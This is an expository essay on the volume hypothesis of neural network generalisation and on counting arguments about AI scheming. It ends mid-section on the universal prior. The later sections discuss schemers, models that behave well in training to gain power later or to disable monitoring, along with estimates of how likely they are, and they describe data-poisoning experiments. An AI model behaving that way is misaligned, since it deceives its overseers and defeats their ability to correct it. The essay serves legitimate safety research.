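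A weak mode can also fail to be a strong mode. Ayanbayev and colleagues construct an example on the real line, but a simpler distribution also works. Let the probability within r of 0 be c√r for r up to ¼, where c is a constant. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, add a block centred at n, with half-width wₙ = 100⁻ⁿ and probability 2c√wₙ, spread uniformly. The total probability is finite, so c can be chosen to make it 1. Around any fixed point other than 0, the probability within r eventually shrinks at least as fast as r, and therefore faster than √r, so 0 is a weak mode. But the ball of radius wₙ around n has twice the probability of the ball of the same radius around 0. Since wₙ becomes arbitrarily small, 0 is not a strong mode.

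In *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators*, Klebanov, Lambley and Sullivan (2025) require a reasonable definition of a mode to select the peak of any continuous density on a finite-dimensional space, and the largest point mass when some points have positive probability. For a mixture of two well-separated copies of a distribution, the modes must come from the copy with more weight. Exactly ten distinct definitions in a large family based on shrinking balls meet these requirements.

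A definition that fixes the radius instead of shrinking it fails the test. If two points 1.2r apart each have probability ½, a ball of radius r around their midpoint contains both, so the midpoint counts as a mode even though it has probability zero. For posteriors with a Gaussian prior, all ten definitions agree if the likelihood is sufficiently regular. Klebanov and colleagues show that they can differ if it is not.

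Modes can also jump when a distribution barely changes. Ayanbayev and colleagues take a Gaussian with mean 1 and add a spike near 1/n whose height stays roughly constant while its width shrinks. For n = 1,000, the spike contains 0.07 per cent of the probability but is more than twice as high as the Gaussian's peak. As n grows, the distributions converge to the Gaussian, whose mode is 1, but their modes converge to 0. So even if the priors of ever wider networks converge to a Gaussian process, their most probable functions need not converge to the most probable function of the limit.

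## Whether training finds what fills the most parameter space

If most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, and training picks among them in proportion to their volume, then training would usually produce a network that generalises. The main reason would be the architecture, which determines how much volume each function gets. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) proposed an idea of this kind and called it the volume hypothesis. Researchers now use the name for several different claims, some about which weight settings exist and others about which ones training reaches.

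### Four versions of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses the name "volume hypothesis" for a claim about volume alone, which is the majority version in the table below. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose) states the other three versions.

| Version | Claim | What it presupposes |
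|---|---|---|
| Majority | Most weight settings that fit the training data generalise | A parameter prior, and a distribution of new inputs |
| Posterior sampling | Training produces weight settings as often as the Bayesian posterior does | A parameter prior, and a likelihood based on the training loss |
| Basin | Training ends in a low-loss region with probability proportional to the prior mass of the basin around it | A parameter prior, and a rule for where each basin ends |
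| Restricted | Between two chosen low-loss regions, the difference in prior mass outweighs any other preference of training | A parameter prior, and the distribution of trained weights |

The majority version could be true even if training reliably found the exceptions. The other three are about training, so knowing the volumes is not enough to tell whether they are true.

Scherlis and Belrose think the posterior-sampling version is probably false for real networks. It holds in principle for a variant of SGD that adds random noise to every step, but only after unrealistically long training. Ordinary gradient descent spreads its results differently from a posterior. For example, suppose the loss is (w₁² + 4w₂²)/2 and both weights start from a standard Gaussian. With a broad prior, a posterior based on this loss is half as wide in w₂ as in w₁. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, w₁ shrinks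 like e^(−t) and w₂ like e^(−4t), so at time t = 2 the results are about 400 times narrower in w₂ than in w₁.

The basin version avoids this problem because it compares whole basins and ignores how results spread within them, but whether it is true depends on what counts as a basin. Suppose a single weight starts uniformly at random between 0 and 10. Gradient descent leads from any start below 8 to a low-loss interval of length 0.1, and from any start above 8 to a low-loss interval of length 1. It therefore ends in the short interval in 80 per cent of runs, although the long one holds 91 per cent of the low-loss volume. The basin version is false here if a basin is the low-loss interval itself, but true by definition if a basin is all the starting points that lead to that interval.

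The restricted version splits the odds between two low-loss regions A and B into two factors:

P(end in A) / P(end in B) = (prior mass of A / prior mass of B) × (preference for A / preference for B)

Training's bias toward a region is the probability that training ends there divided by the region's prior mass. If region A has 10⁵⁰ times the prior mass of region B, and training is biased toward B by a factor of 10²⁰, training still ends in A 10³⁰ times as often as in B. The restricted version of the claim allows training to be strongly biased, provided that differences in prior mass are larger.

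### From random functions to trained networks

The hypothesis grew out of work on networks with random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that these networks compute some functions vastly more often than others, and that the common functions tend to be simple, meaning they have short descriptions.

A calculation for very wide ReLU networks without biases shows one reason for this. For two inputs 60° apart, the outputs have a correlation across random draws of the weights of 0.61 with one hidden layer and 0.90 with ten. With ten layers, they have the same sign about 85 per cent of the time. A random network of this kind therefore tends to give the same label to quite different inputs, which favours functions constant over large regions.

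Mingard and colleagues then connected random networks to training by finding that how often SGD reaches different functions resembles the Bayesian posterior probabilities of those functions. But they calculated the posterior with a Gaussian process approximation. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that this approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks.

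The preference for simple functions also depends on how one draws the weights. Mingard and colleagues returned to this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025). Pakman and colleagues summarise the findings: the probability of a function can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises, but moving the network towards a "chaotic" regime weakens this bias and harms generalisation.

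Random weights favour simple functions only for some combinations of architecture and parameter prior. In a chaotic network, for example, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. An extreme case is a wide tanh network without biases whose weights are so large that every hidden unit outputs almost exactly 1 or −1. For two inputs only 8° apart, the correlation between the outputs is 0.91 with one hidden layer, 0.52 with three and 0.02 with ten. With ten layers, the two outputs have the same sign only 51 per cent of the time, so the label of one input gives almost no information about the label of the other.

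### Why most interpolating networks can generalise

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that most networks that fit the training data generalize well, given enough examples and a "teacher" network that labels every input correctly. If a network with random weights has probability p of computing the teacher's function, about ln(1/p)/ε training examples are enough for a random network that fits them all to have an error below ε.

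The proof treats sampling from the posterior as a search that draws random networks one after another and keeps the first one that fits all the training examples. If p is one in a million and ε is 10 per cent, the first 5.3 million draws include a copy of the teacher with probability 99.5 per cent, and the search stops there if it hasn't already. A function with an error of at least 10 per cent fits 200 random examples with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance that any such function among the 5.3 million draws fits them is at most 0.4 per cent. The search therefore returns a function with an error below 10 per cent at least 99 per cent of the time.

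The general theorem uses slightly cruder estimates. It guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of examples exceeds

[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For the same numbers, the requirement is about 300 examples. It grows slowly as p shrinks because it depends on p only through its logarithm. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 23,000 examples are enough.

Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of interpolating networks that have high error. With p at one in a million and 1,000 training examples, networks with an error of 10 per cent or more make up at most about a millionth of them, for all but roughly one training set in a million. This share shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

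The theorem is useful only if p isn't too small, and redundancy in the weights keeps p from being too small. Suppose every weight and bias takes one of 16 values, including zero, with equal probability. The teacher has 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 10 units and one output. The student, the network we train, has 1,000 units in each hidden layer. It copies the teacher if 10 units in each hidden layer and the output unit have the teacher's weights and biases, and their weights from the other 990 units in the layer before are zero. Those other units' own incoming weights and biases can be anything, so only 21,131 of the student's 2,014,001 weights and biases need particular values.

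Giving each hidden unit a scaling factor lowers this number further, because setting the factor to zero switches off all the unit's incoming weights at once. Common normalisation methods add such factors.

| What has to be right | Number of values | Examples sufficient for an error below 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight of the student | 2,014,001 | 55.8 million |
| A copy of the teacher inside the student | 21,131 | 586,000 |
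| The same, with scaling factors | 6,312 | 175,000 |
| Every weight of the teacher alone | 341 | 9,500 |

The first and last rows use the standard bound for a finite set of functions, and all rows use δ = 0.01. The student needs far fewer examples than its size suggests, but still many more than the teacher.

A different choice of parameters can remove this advantage. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as strings of bits, where the computer ignores everything after an end marker. If we draw strings of 1,000 bits at random, a program that needs only 20 bits has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, because the other 980 bits are free. About 300 examples are then enough to learn it. If we instead remove the ignored bits and give equal probability to every valid program of up to 1,000 bits, the set of programs stays the same, but each has a probability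 not far above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and learning the 20-bit program takes roughly 7,000 examples.

The main weakness of the theory is that nobody knows how small a teacher can be for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match ResNet18's 30 per cent error on the ImageNet photographs if a teacher with about 241,000 parameters existed. They say they can't check this directly, because standard training may fail to find so small a network even if it exists.

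### Continuous weights and wrong labels

Copying a teacher requires some weights to have exact values. With continuous weights, such copies have zero volume, so p can be zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) allows these weights to vary slightly around the teacher's values. This gives the copies positive volume, but the network must still compute nearly the same function when its weights move a little. Small changes can grow from layer to layer, so in general the allowed variation shrinks exponentially with the teacher's depth.

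They draw weights uniformly from a box and keep those whose outputs match the training labels to within a set tolerance. If a teacher of width w and depth d approximates the target closely enough, the error of a random interpolating network of width W and depth D is at most of the order of

w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of examples. This leaves out logarithms and factors for the number of inputs and outputs. For a student with 10 layers of 1,000 units and a teacher with three layers of 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the student has about 10 million weights. The size of the box enters the bound only through a logarithm, so the guarantee isn't sensitive to the exact choice.

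Real training sets contain wrong labels, and an interpolating network has to fit those too. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with binary weights when a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. If the errors are independent of the inputs, a random interpolating network has a test error close to 2ε(1 − ε) when the test labels have the same noise.

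With 10 per cent of labels wrong, the random interpolating network has an error of 18 per cent. The best possible predictor would have an error of 10 per cent, because it would disagree only with the wrong labels. The random network behaves as if it also flipped 10 per cent of its own answers, so it disagrees with a noisy label when exactly one of the two is flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9. Harel and colleagues call this tempered overfitting, because fitting the noise raises the error by a limited amount. If the label errors can depend on the inputs, their upper bound on the network's error is about 28 per cent.

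The result requires at least 16 layers, and their width must grow faster than the number of examples to the power ¾. The total number of hidden units must still stay well below the number of examples, but the number of weights can far exceed it.

Madhow and Wang cover continuous weights and labels that an adversary has changed, but their guarantee is weaker. When a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly W × ε, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network of width 100, the bound reaches 100 per cent when 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. It also holds only over a range of training set sizes and eventually grows with more data.

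All of these theorems describe randomly drawn weights. As Buzaglo and colleagues note, a training algorithm that generalises badly would have to favour a very small subset of the interpolating networks. The theorems don't rule out such an algorithm, or one that does much better than a random draw.

### Drawing weights until one fits

The most direct test compares trained networks with random ones that fit the same examples. Chiang and colleagues found the random networks by drawing weights until a network fit the examples, a procedure they called Guess and Check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) applies it to products of matrices, accepting weights when the training loss is below a threshold instead of requiring an exact fit.

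Guess and Check works only for tiny training sets. If the two labels are equally likely and predictions are independent, a random function fits 32 examples with probability 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. A random network's predictions aren't independent, but its chance of fitting also falls roughly exponentially with the number of examples.

Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks with similar loss, normalised for the size of the weights. They found similar test accuracy and concluded that the architecture matters more than SGD. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the similar accuracy to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

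Peleg and Hein used the small image classifier LeNet and 16 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. They collected 2,000 networks with perfect training accuracy for each method and each way of drawing the weights.

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

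The scale of the weights makes no difference to Guess and Check, because multiplying a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change which label it predicts. But scale matters a lot for SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, so an example can have almost no loss as soon as the network classifies it correctly. The gradient from one example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the correct label's output minus the other label's. This factor is 0.27 when z is 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when z is 20. With large starting weights, SGD effectively stops soon after it fits the examples.

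In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. The networks already fitted the training set perfectly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. SGD is therefore biased toward some interpolating networks over others, which contradicts the posterior-sampling version in this setting.

Whether the majority version holds depends on how accurate a network must be to count as generalising. An average accuracy of 82.8 per cent is far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the architecture clearly helps. But Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as those SGD finds make up only a small part of the volume of interpolating networks.

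Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks, using three architectures and two image datasets. Increasing width improved the accuracy of SGD but barely changed the accuracy of Guess and Check or the probability that a random network fits the training data. Increasing depth lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, and either lowered the accuracy of SGD or left it about the same. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. The training sets had at most 32 examples, and they don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

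Chiang and colleagues reported that wider random networks generalise better among networks with similar normalised loss. They normalised by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. Average generalisation over all interpolating networks, which needs no normalisation, showed almost no trend with width.

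### Estimating the density of good and bad solutions

For larger training sets, researchers estimate volumes without sampling random networks until one fits. Pakman and colleagues do this for networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, using a method from physics that counts a system's arrangements at each energy. They estimate the density of states g(A, Q), which is the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

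The method, named after Fugao Wang and David Landau, uses a random walk through the weight settings. Each step proposes to flip a few weights and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(current A, Q) / g(proposed A, Q))

The walk therefore moves freely towards rare combinations of accuracies and only occasionally towards common ones. The true g is unknown, so the algorithm starts with the same estimate for every combination. After every step, it multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which makes return visits less likely. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and continues with finer corrections.

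The ratio of the final estimates gives the relative sizes of the combinations. If one combination contains a million times as many weight settings as another, an ordinary random walk would visit it about a million times as often. To visit both equally often, the algorithm has to give the larger one an estimate a million times as high.

Pakman and colleagues trained three small image classifiers on 30, 300 or 600 examples from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), which have ten classes each. For each case, they found the test accuracy at which the density of interpolating networks peaks. The density falls so quickly on both sides that a random interpolating network would almost certainly have an accuracy near the peak. They subtracted the accuracy at the peak from the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set.

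| Data and model | Gap at 30 examples | Gap at 300 | Gap at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Every gap is smaller at 600 examples than at 30, although the deeper MNIST model's gap rises again after 300. That rise may be noise, since this model's accuracy under gradient descent varied by 4 to 6 points between runs.

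The accuracy gap has to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent, so it may shrink even if random networks aren't catching up. Another measure is the ratio of their error rates. For the base model on MNIST, the random network's error was 71.5 per cent at 30 examples, against 41.3 per cent for gradient descent. At 600 examples the errors were 25.0 and 11.5 per cent, so the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. It also rose for the other two MNIST models, but fell for all three Fashion-MNIST models. When the random network is compared with SGD, which did worse than full gradient descent on MNIST, the base model's ratio on MNIST fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The evidence that the advantage of training disappears with more data is stronger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

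Binary weights make the volumes easy to define. The base model has 75,958 weights and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, and a volume is a count of settings, which is finite and doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. But gradient descent needs small steps, which binary weights don't allow, so Pakman and colleagues used a training method that updates real-valued weights and rounds them to 1 or −1 when the network makes predictions. As a result, training didn't move through the same space that the random walk explored.

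The calculations are also slow. The longest took 645 hours, even though Pakman and colleagues estimated the density only over a range of about 10 percentage points of test accuracy around the peak. They describe the study as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of modern training.

Density estimates for continuous weights have been more favourable to the hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the Wang–Landau method to a small network that learns to separate points on a spiral. Among settings with zero training error, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better. Pakman and colleagues report that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined this approach with techniques for simulating molecules. At low training loss, the density in many of their models peaked at a test performance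 similar to or better than that of carefully optimised SGD, but in one example the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict between these results and those of Peleg and Hein to the number of examples, which was small in the Guess and Check experiments and large in those of Yang and colleagues. The gaps in their own results fit this explanation but are still 5 to 14 points at 600 examples. The studies also differ in their tasks, architectures, types of weights and optimisers, so the number of examples may not be the only cause. For instance, greater width improved random interpolating networks in five of six comparisons with binary networks, while Peleg and Hein found almost no effect.

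### The volume around one trained network

None of these methods works for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume of the neighbourhood around one trained network. They start at its weights, pick a random direction, and search for the distance at which the change in the network's predictions reaches a set limit, measured by the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The neighbourhood consists of all the points they can reach in a straight line from the trained weights without crossing this limit.

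If r is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood in a random direction and n is the number of weights, the neighbourhood's ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. This average is very hard to estimate because rare directions with a large r dominate it. For example, the neighbourhood might be an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.01 along the other half. Almost every random direction gives r ≈ 0.014, so the estimate would be the volume of a ball with that radius. The ellipsoid has the volume of a ball of radius 0.1, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

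Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by favouring directions in which the loss is flat, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They use information from the Adam optimiser to find these directions. The method can still miss most of the volume, but the chance of an estimate more than k times the true value is at most 1/k, so in practice the results are lower bounds.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from the initialisation distribution lands in the neighbourhood with probability

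1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

This is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros, or between 11 and 12 zeros per weight. That is about 1.2 billion bits of information, more than the roughly 1 billion needed to store the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The true probability could be much larger than the estimate. Many trained weights could also lie far from the centre of the initialisation distribution, where a Gaussian has very little probability.

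The figure depends on how much the predictions are allowed to change. The limit here was a KL divergence of 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms) on a sample of 10,926 tokens. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume is roughly proportional to the limit to the power n/2, so lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.0001 would divide the probability by another 10ⁿ, adding about 31 million zeros after the decimal point. The figure also depends on the prior. Some neighbourhoods have infinite ordinary volume, for instance because weights attached to pixels that are always blank don't affect the predictions. The probability that a Gaussian prior gives these neighbourhoods depends on the prior's width.

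The absolute figure is therefore less informative than comparisons under the same limit and prior. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, and poisoned one by adding a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss, but it generalised worse and ended with a smaller neighbourhood than the other network. Its neighbourhood had been larger earlier in training, but the order reversed at around step 30,000, when the two networks' losses on other images also diverged.

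This agrees with the idea that networks which generalise badly are more complex and fill less space, but it doesn't establish the majority version. The total space that bad networks fill depends on the number of bad neighbourhoods as well as the volume of each. If each bad neighbourhood were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than each good one but there were 10²⁰⁰⁰ times as many, bad networks would still fill nearly all of the space. Scherlis and Belrose say that confirming or refuting any specific version needs more research.

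They propose a more direct test of the versions that concern training. It would measure the set of starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, rather than the neighbourhood of the trained weights. The prior mass of that set is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so one could compare it with the volume of the networks that show the behaviour.

### Whether volume explains anything

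Pakman and colleagues object that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalisation. They call it ill-defined because whether a network generalises depends on new inputs and their correct labels, which the training set doesn't determine. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which they consider a well-defined property of the distribution that random weights induce over functions.

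The single neuron from the first section shows that they are right about unqualified claims. Its posterior put three quarters of its probability on the function that always gives label 1, so most interpolating weight settings generalise if the correct label at the unseen input is 1, and most don't if it is 0. The architecture, parameter prior and training set are the same in both cases. However, the majority version is well defined once the correct labels and the distribution of new inputs are specified. Pakman and colleagues use this version when they measure accuracy on the MNIST test set.

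The argument is partly tautological. If training samples the posterior, saying that it usually generalises because most of the posterior generalises only restates the result. But the premise that training samples the posterior can be tested, and Peleg and Hein's experiments show that it can fail. We also need to explain why good solutions fill so much of the parameter space. Buzaglo and colleagues do this without circularity by proving that the large volume follows from the redundancy of the weights and the existence of a small teacher network.

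The architecture and the parameter prior determine the induced prior over functions, but saying that this prior favours simple functions requires a measure of complexity. Simplicity bias predicts good generalisation only if the correct function is also simple by that measure. If a fair coin decides the label of every unseen input, every network has an expected test accuracy of 50 per cent, however simple its function is and however much of parameter space that function fills.

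## Inferring what training produces by counting possibilities

People sometimes predict what training will produce by comparing how many models of each kind it could produce. If far more of the possible models have some property than lack it, they expect the trained model to have it. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. There is a space of possible models, with some way of comparing the sizes of its subsets.
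2. Among the models in this space that do well in training, most have property P.
3. Training does not favour the models without P over those with it.

The conclusion is that a trained model will probably have P. Premise 2 is a "most" claim, so it needs a measure, and premise 3 connects that measure to training. As in the restricted version of the volume hypothesis, the conclusion can still hold when training is biased against P if the difference in size is large enough.

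### Two arguments about scheming

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses arguments of this form about schemers. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training to gain power later, for goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to value gold coins, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, since any of these could give it a reason to score well now and seek power later. There seem to be many more goals of this kind, so according to the "strict counting argument", training will probably select a schemer.

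Carlsmith gives this version less weight, because training might favour one class of model regardless of how many goals each class contains. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob ate without knowing which food Bob likes. In a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91 per cent if every restaurant is equally likely and 33 per cent if every cuisine is equally likely.

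He prefers a "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so unless we know why training would avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that the argument isn't especially principled. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, assuming that the model pursues goals and understands its own situation.

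Carlsmith also explains why a large count may not matter. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 training updates that each halved the remaining possibilities could cancel the difference. But these updates would have to remove schemers faster than they remove other models. Schemers score well by assumption, so pressure towards higher reward doesn't automatically do this.

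One reason training might select against scheming is the extra reasoning it requires. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith considers a model that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence. If it uses ten of them to work out that good behaviour now will bring power later, it loses 0.1 per cent of its sequential computation. The simpler goal that scheming allows would save at most a millionth of its parameters. He guesses that the lost computation outweighs the saved parameters, but warns that the calculation may not apply to real models.

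### The principle of indifference

Applied to training, the principle of indifference assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that counting arguments depend on this principle and that the principle is invalid.

The main problem is that the answer depends on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. What is the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle?

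| What is uniform | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints, along the circle | The second endpoint is in the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, over the disc | The midpoint is in a central disc with half the radius | 1/4 |

Each row describes a definite procedure with a correct answer, but the phrase "a random chord" doesn't specify which procedure to use. The same ambiguity arose when we made a slope uniform in one case and its cube uniform in another.

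A finite list doesn't remove the problem, because we can divide the same possibilities into a different list, as in the restaurant example. At the extreme, we could list only "it happens" and "it doesn't", and give every event a probability of one half.

Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's restriction on the principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, Huemer proposes that we apply indifference to the first and derive the probabilities of the second from it. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. A uniform distribution over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that the side is under half a metre, while a uniform distribution over volumes gives 1/8. If the machine sets the side length, which then determines the volume, Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

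An explanation of a trained network starts with its initial weights, the data and the training procedure. Software draws the initial weights from a known distribution, so we don't need the principle of indifference to assign their probabilities. We don't know how training turns those weights into trained models, and we can't learn that from the principle of indifference.

Huemer's rule would allow indifference over goals if a model's goal were a basic part of it that explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They argue that networks trained as a whole usually outperform ones assembled from reusable parts, so we shouldn't expect a separate component that could hold any goal. Even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. In their example, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier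 rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system would pick one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the room forever, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital.

Carlsmith also thinks a model's goals will probably be entangled with the rest of its cognition. But in a reply to the essay, he objected that explicit goals can still explain behaviour, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York.

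Even if goals were basic, we would still need a way to count them. No uniform distribution exists over an infinite list, and to make a finite list we must decide whether "make paperclips" is one goal or a separate goal for every size of paperclip. We could also split "collect gold coins" into many goals that differ only in how the model chooses between equally good routes to a coin.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

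Belrose and Pope's strongest objection is a parallel argument whose conclusion we can check. A network that generalises must give particular answers on new inputs, while one that only fits the training data can give any answers there. Many more functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by this argument we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

They use an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions from questions to answers is therefore

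19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The training set contained 992 questions. Fixing their answers leaves the answers to the other 99,999,008 questions free, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly. If we pick one at random, it answers each new question correctly with probability 1/19,999. Belrose and Pope's software couldn't calculate the share of these functions that get more than half of the new questions right, because the number was too small. An approximation gives about 1 in 10^185,000,000.

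Yet networks trained on this task generalise. The set of functions is finite here, so a uniform distribution over it exists and the first two premises are true. Premise 3 is therefore false by an enormous margin. The no-free-lunch theorems use the same uniform distribution.

Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that at least some networks can compute the bad functions. The researchers poisoned networks, as Scherlis and Belrose later did, and got nearly perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53 per cent, compared with 98.5 per cent for ordinary training and 50 per cent for guessing.

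The parallel argument refutes the step from "more functions" to "more likely". It doesn't show that schemers are rare, because a test set can expose an overfitting network but can't distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal. An overfitting network fails on new examples of the same kind as the training data, while a schemer would do well on them.

In his reply, Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob, this time imagining that he recently went golfing in a city with 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. We learn that Bob doesn't choose his leisure activities by count, but we learn little about whether he prefers Chinese or Mexican food. Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference in ordinary cases. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to suspect each of them about equally. The obvious unit to count in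 that case is the person, but trained models have no comparable unit.

We can make the hazy argument more precise by letting c be the probability that training selects in proportion to a particular count. If schemers make up 99 per cent of that count and c is 20 per cent, the probability of a schemer is at least 19.8 per cent. The addition experiment reduces c to practically zero for a count of functions, because generalisation would have been almost impossible if training selected in proportion to that count. The experiment can't reduce c this way for a count of unspecified "ways" to become a schemer, but there is also no evidence for any particular value of c.

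### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who has defended counting arguments for scheming, agreed in the discussion below the essay that counting functions doesn't work, but said that his own arguments count parameterisations or algorithms. In his example, a learner sees points on a straight line. Only one line passes through them, and many other functions also fit. But a huge number of programs compute the line, because one can add irrelevant code to a short program that computes it.

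This change reverses the prediction for addition. Suppose we choose programs by tossing a coin for each bit, so that a program of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Specifying one of 19,999 answers takes about 14.3 bits, so a table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it is about 2^13,200, or 10^3,970, times as probable as all the programs that store the answers in a table.

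Allowing any answer to new questions doesn't raise the total probability of the tables. Each answer added to a table multiplies the number of possible tables by 19,999 but makes each one 19,999 times less probable.

In a similar calculation for schemers, Carlsmith considers a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals, so selecting a typical one takes about 50 bits. Suppose the intended goal is typical and nearly any goal would motivate scheming. A program with the intended goal has to get those 50 bits right, while a scheming program can have any values there but needs some number m of extra bits for the reasoning that connects good behaviour now with power later. Schemers therefore outnumber programs with the intended goal only if m is less than about 50.

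If everything else takes the same number of bits, schemers outweigh models with the intended goal by a factor of 2^(50 − m). With m = 40 the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of schemers, and with m = 60 they are 1,024 to 1 against. The number of possible goals affects the odds only through the number of bits needed to specify the intended one, so a long list of schemer-like goals can't settle the odds without a value for m, which nobody has measured. A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay argues more generally that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same calculation, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free.

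Belrose objected that there may be no fact about which algorithm a network runs. For example, a network that outputs 2x for an input x could be doubling x or adding x to itself, and its weights may not determine which description is correct. Two researchers who map the same weights to different algorithms can therefore get different totals for each kind of algorithm.

How much this objection matters depends on P. If P is a behaviour, such as giving correct answers on new questions, we can assign it a probability from a measure on weights without identifying any algorithm. Scheming is harder because its definition concerns why a model behaves well. We could replace that definition with a behavioural one, such as doing well in training but disabling monitoring in a specified set of situations. That would avoid the objection, but it might include some models that aren't schemers and miss some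 that are.

Counting weight settings is closer to actual training. If the settings are weighted by the initialisation distribution, premise 2 becomes a definite claim about how probable schemers are among networks that do well in training. Belrose replied that this claim is empirical and could easily be false, and that nobody had argued for it. Hubinger himself said that we don't understand parameter space well enough to make such a count effectively. Even if the count were correct, premise 3 would remain uncertain, because experiments support only some versions of the volume hypothesis.

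### The universal prior depends on the machine

Hubinger said that he usually thinks of counting over infinite strings of bits. The standard way to make this precise is the universal prior, which feeds random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program. The prior probability of an output s is

P(s) = sum of 2^(−length of x), over all programs x that output s

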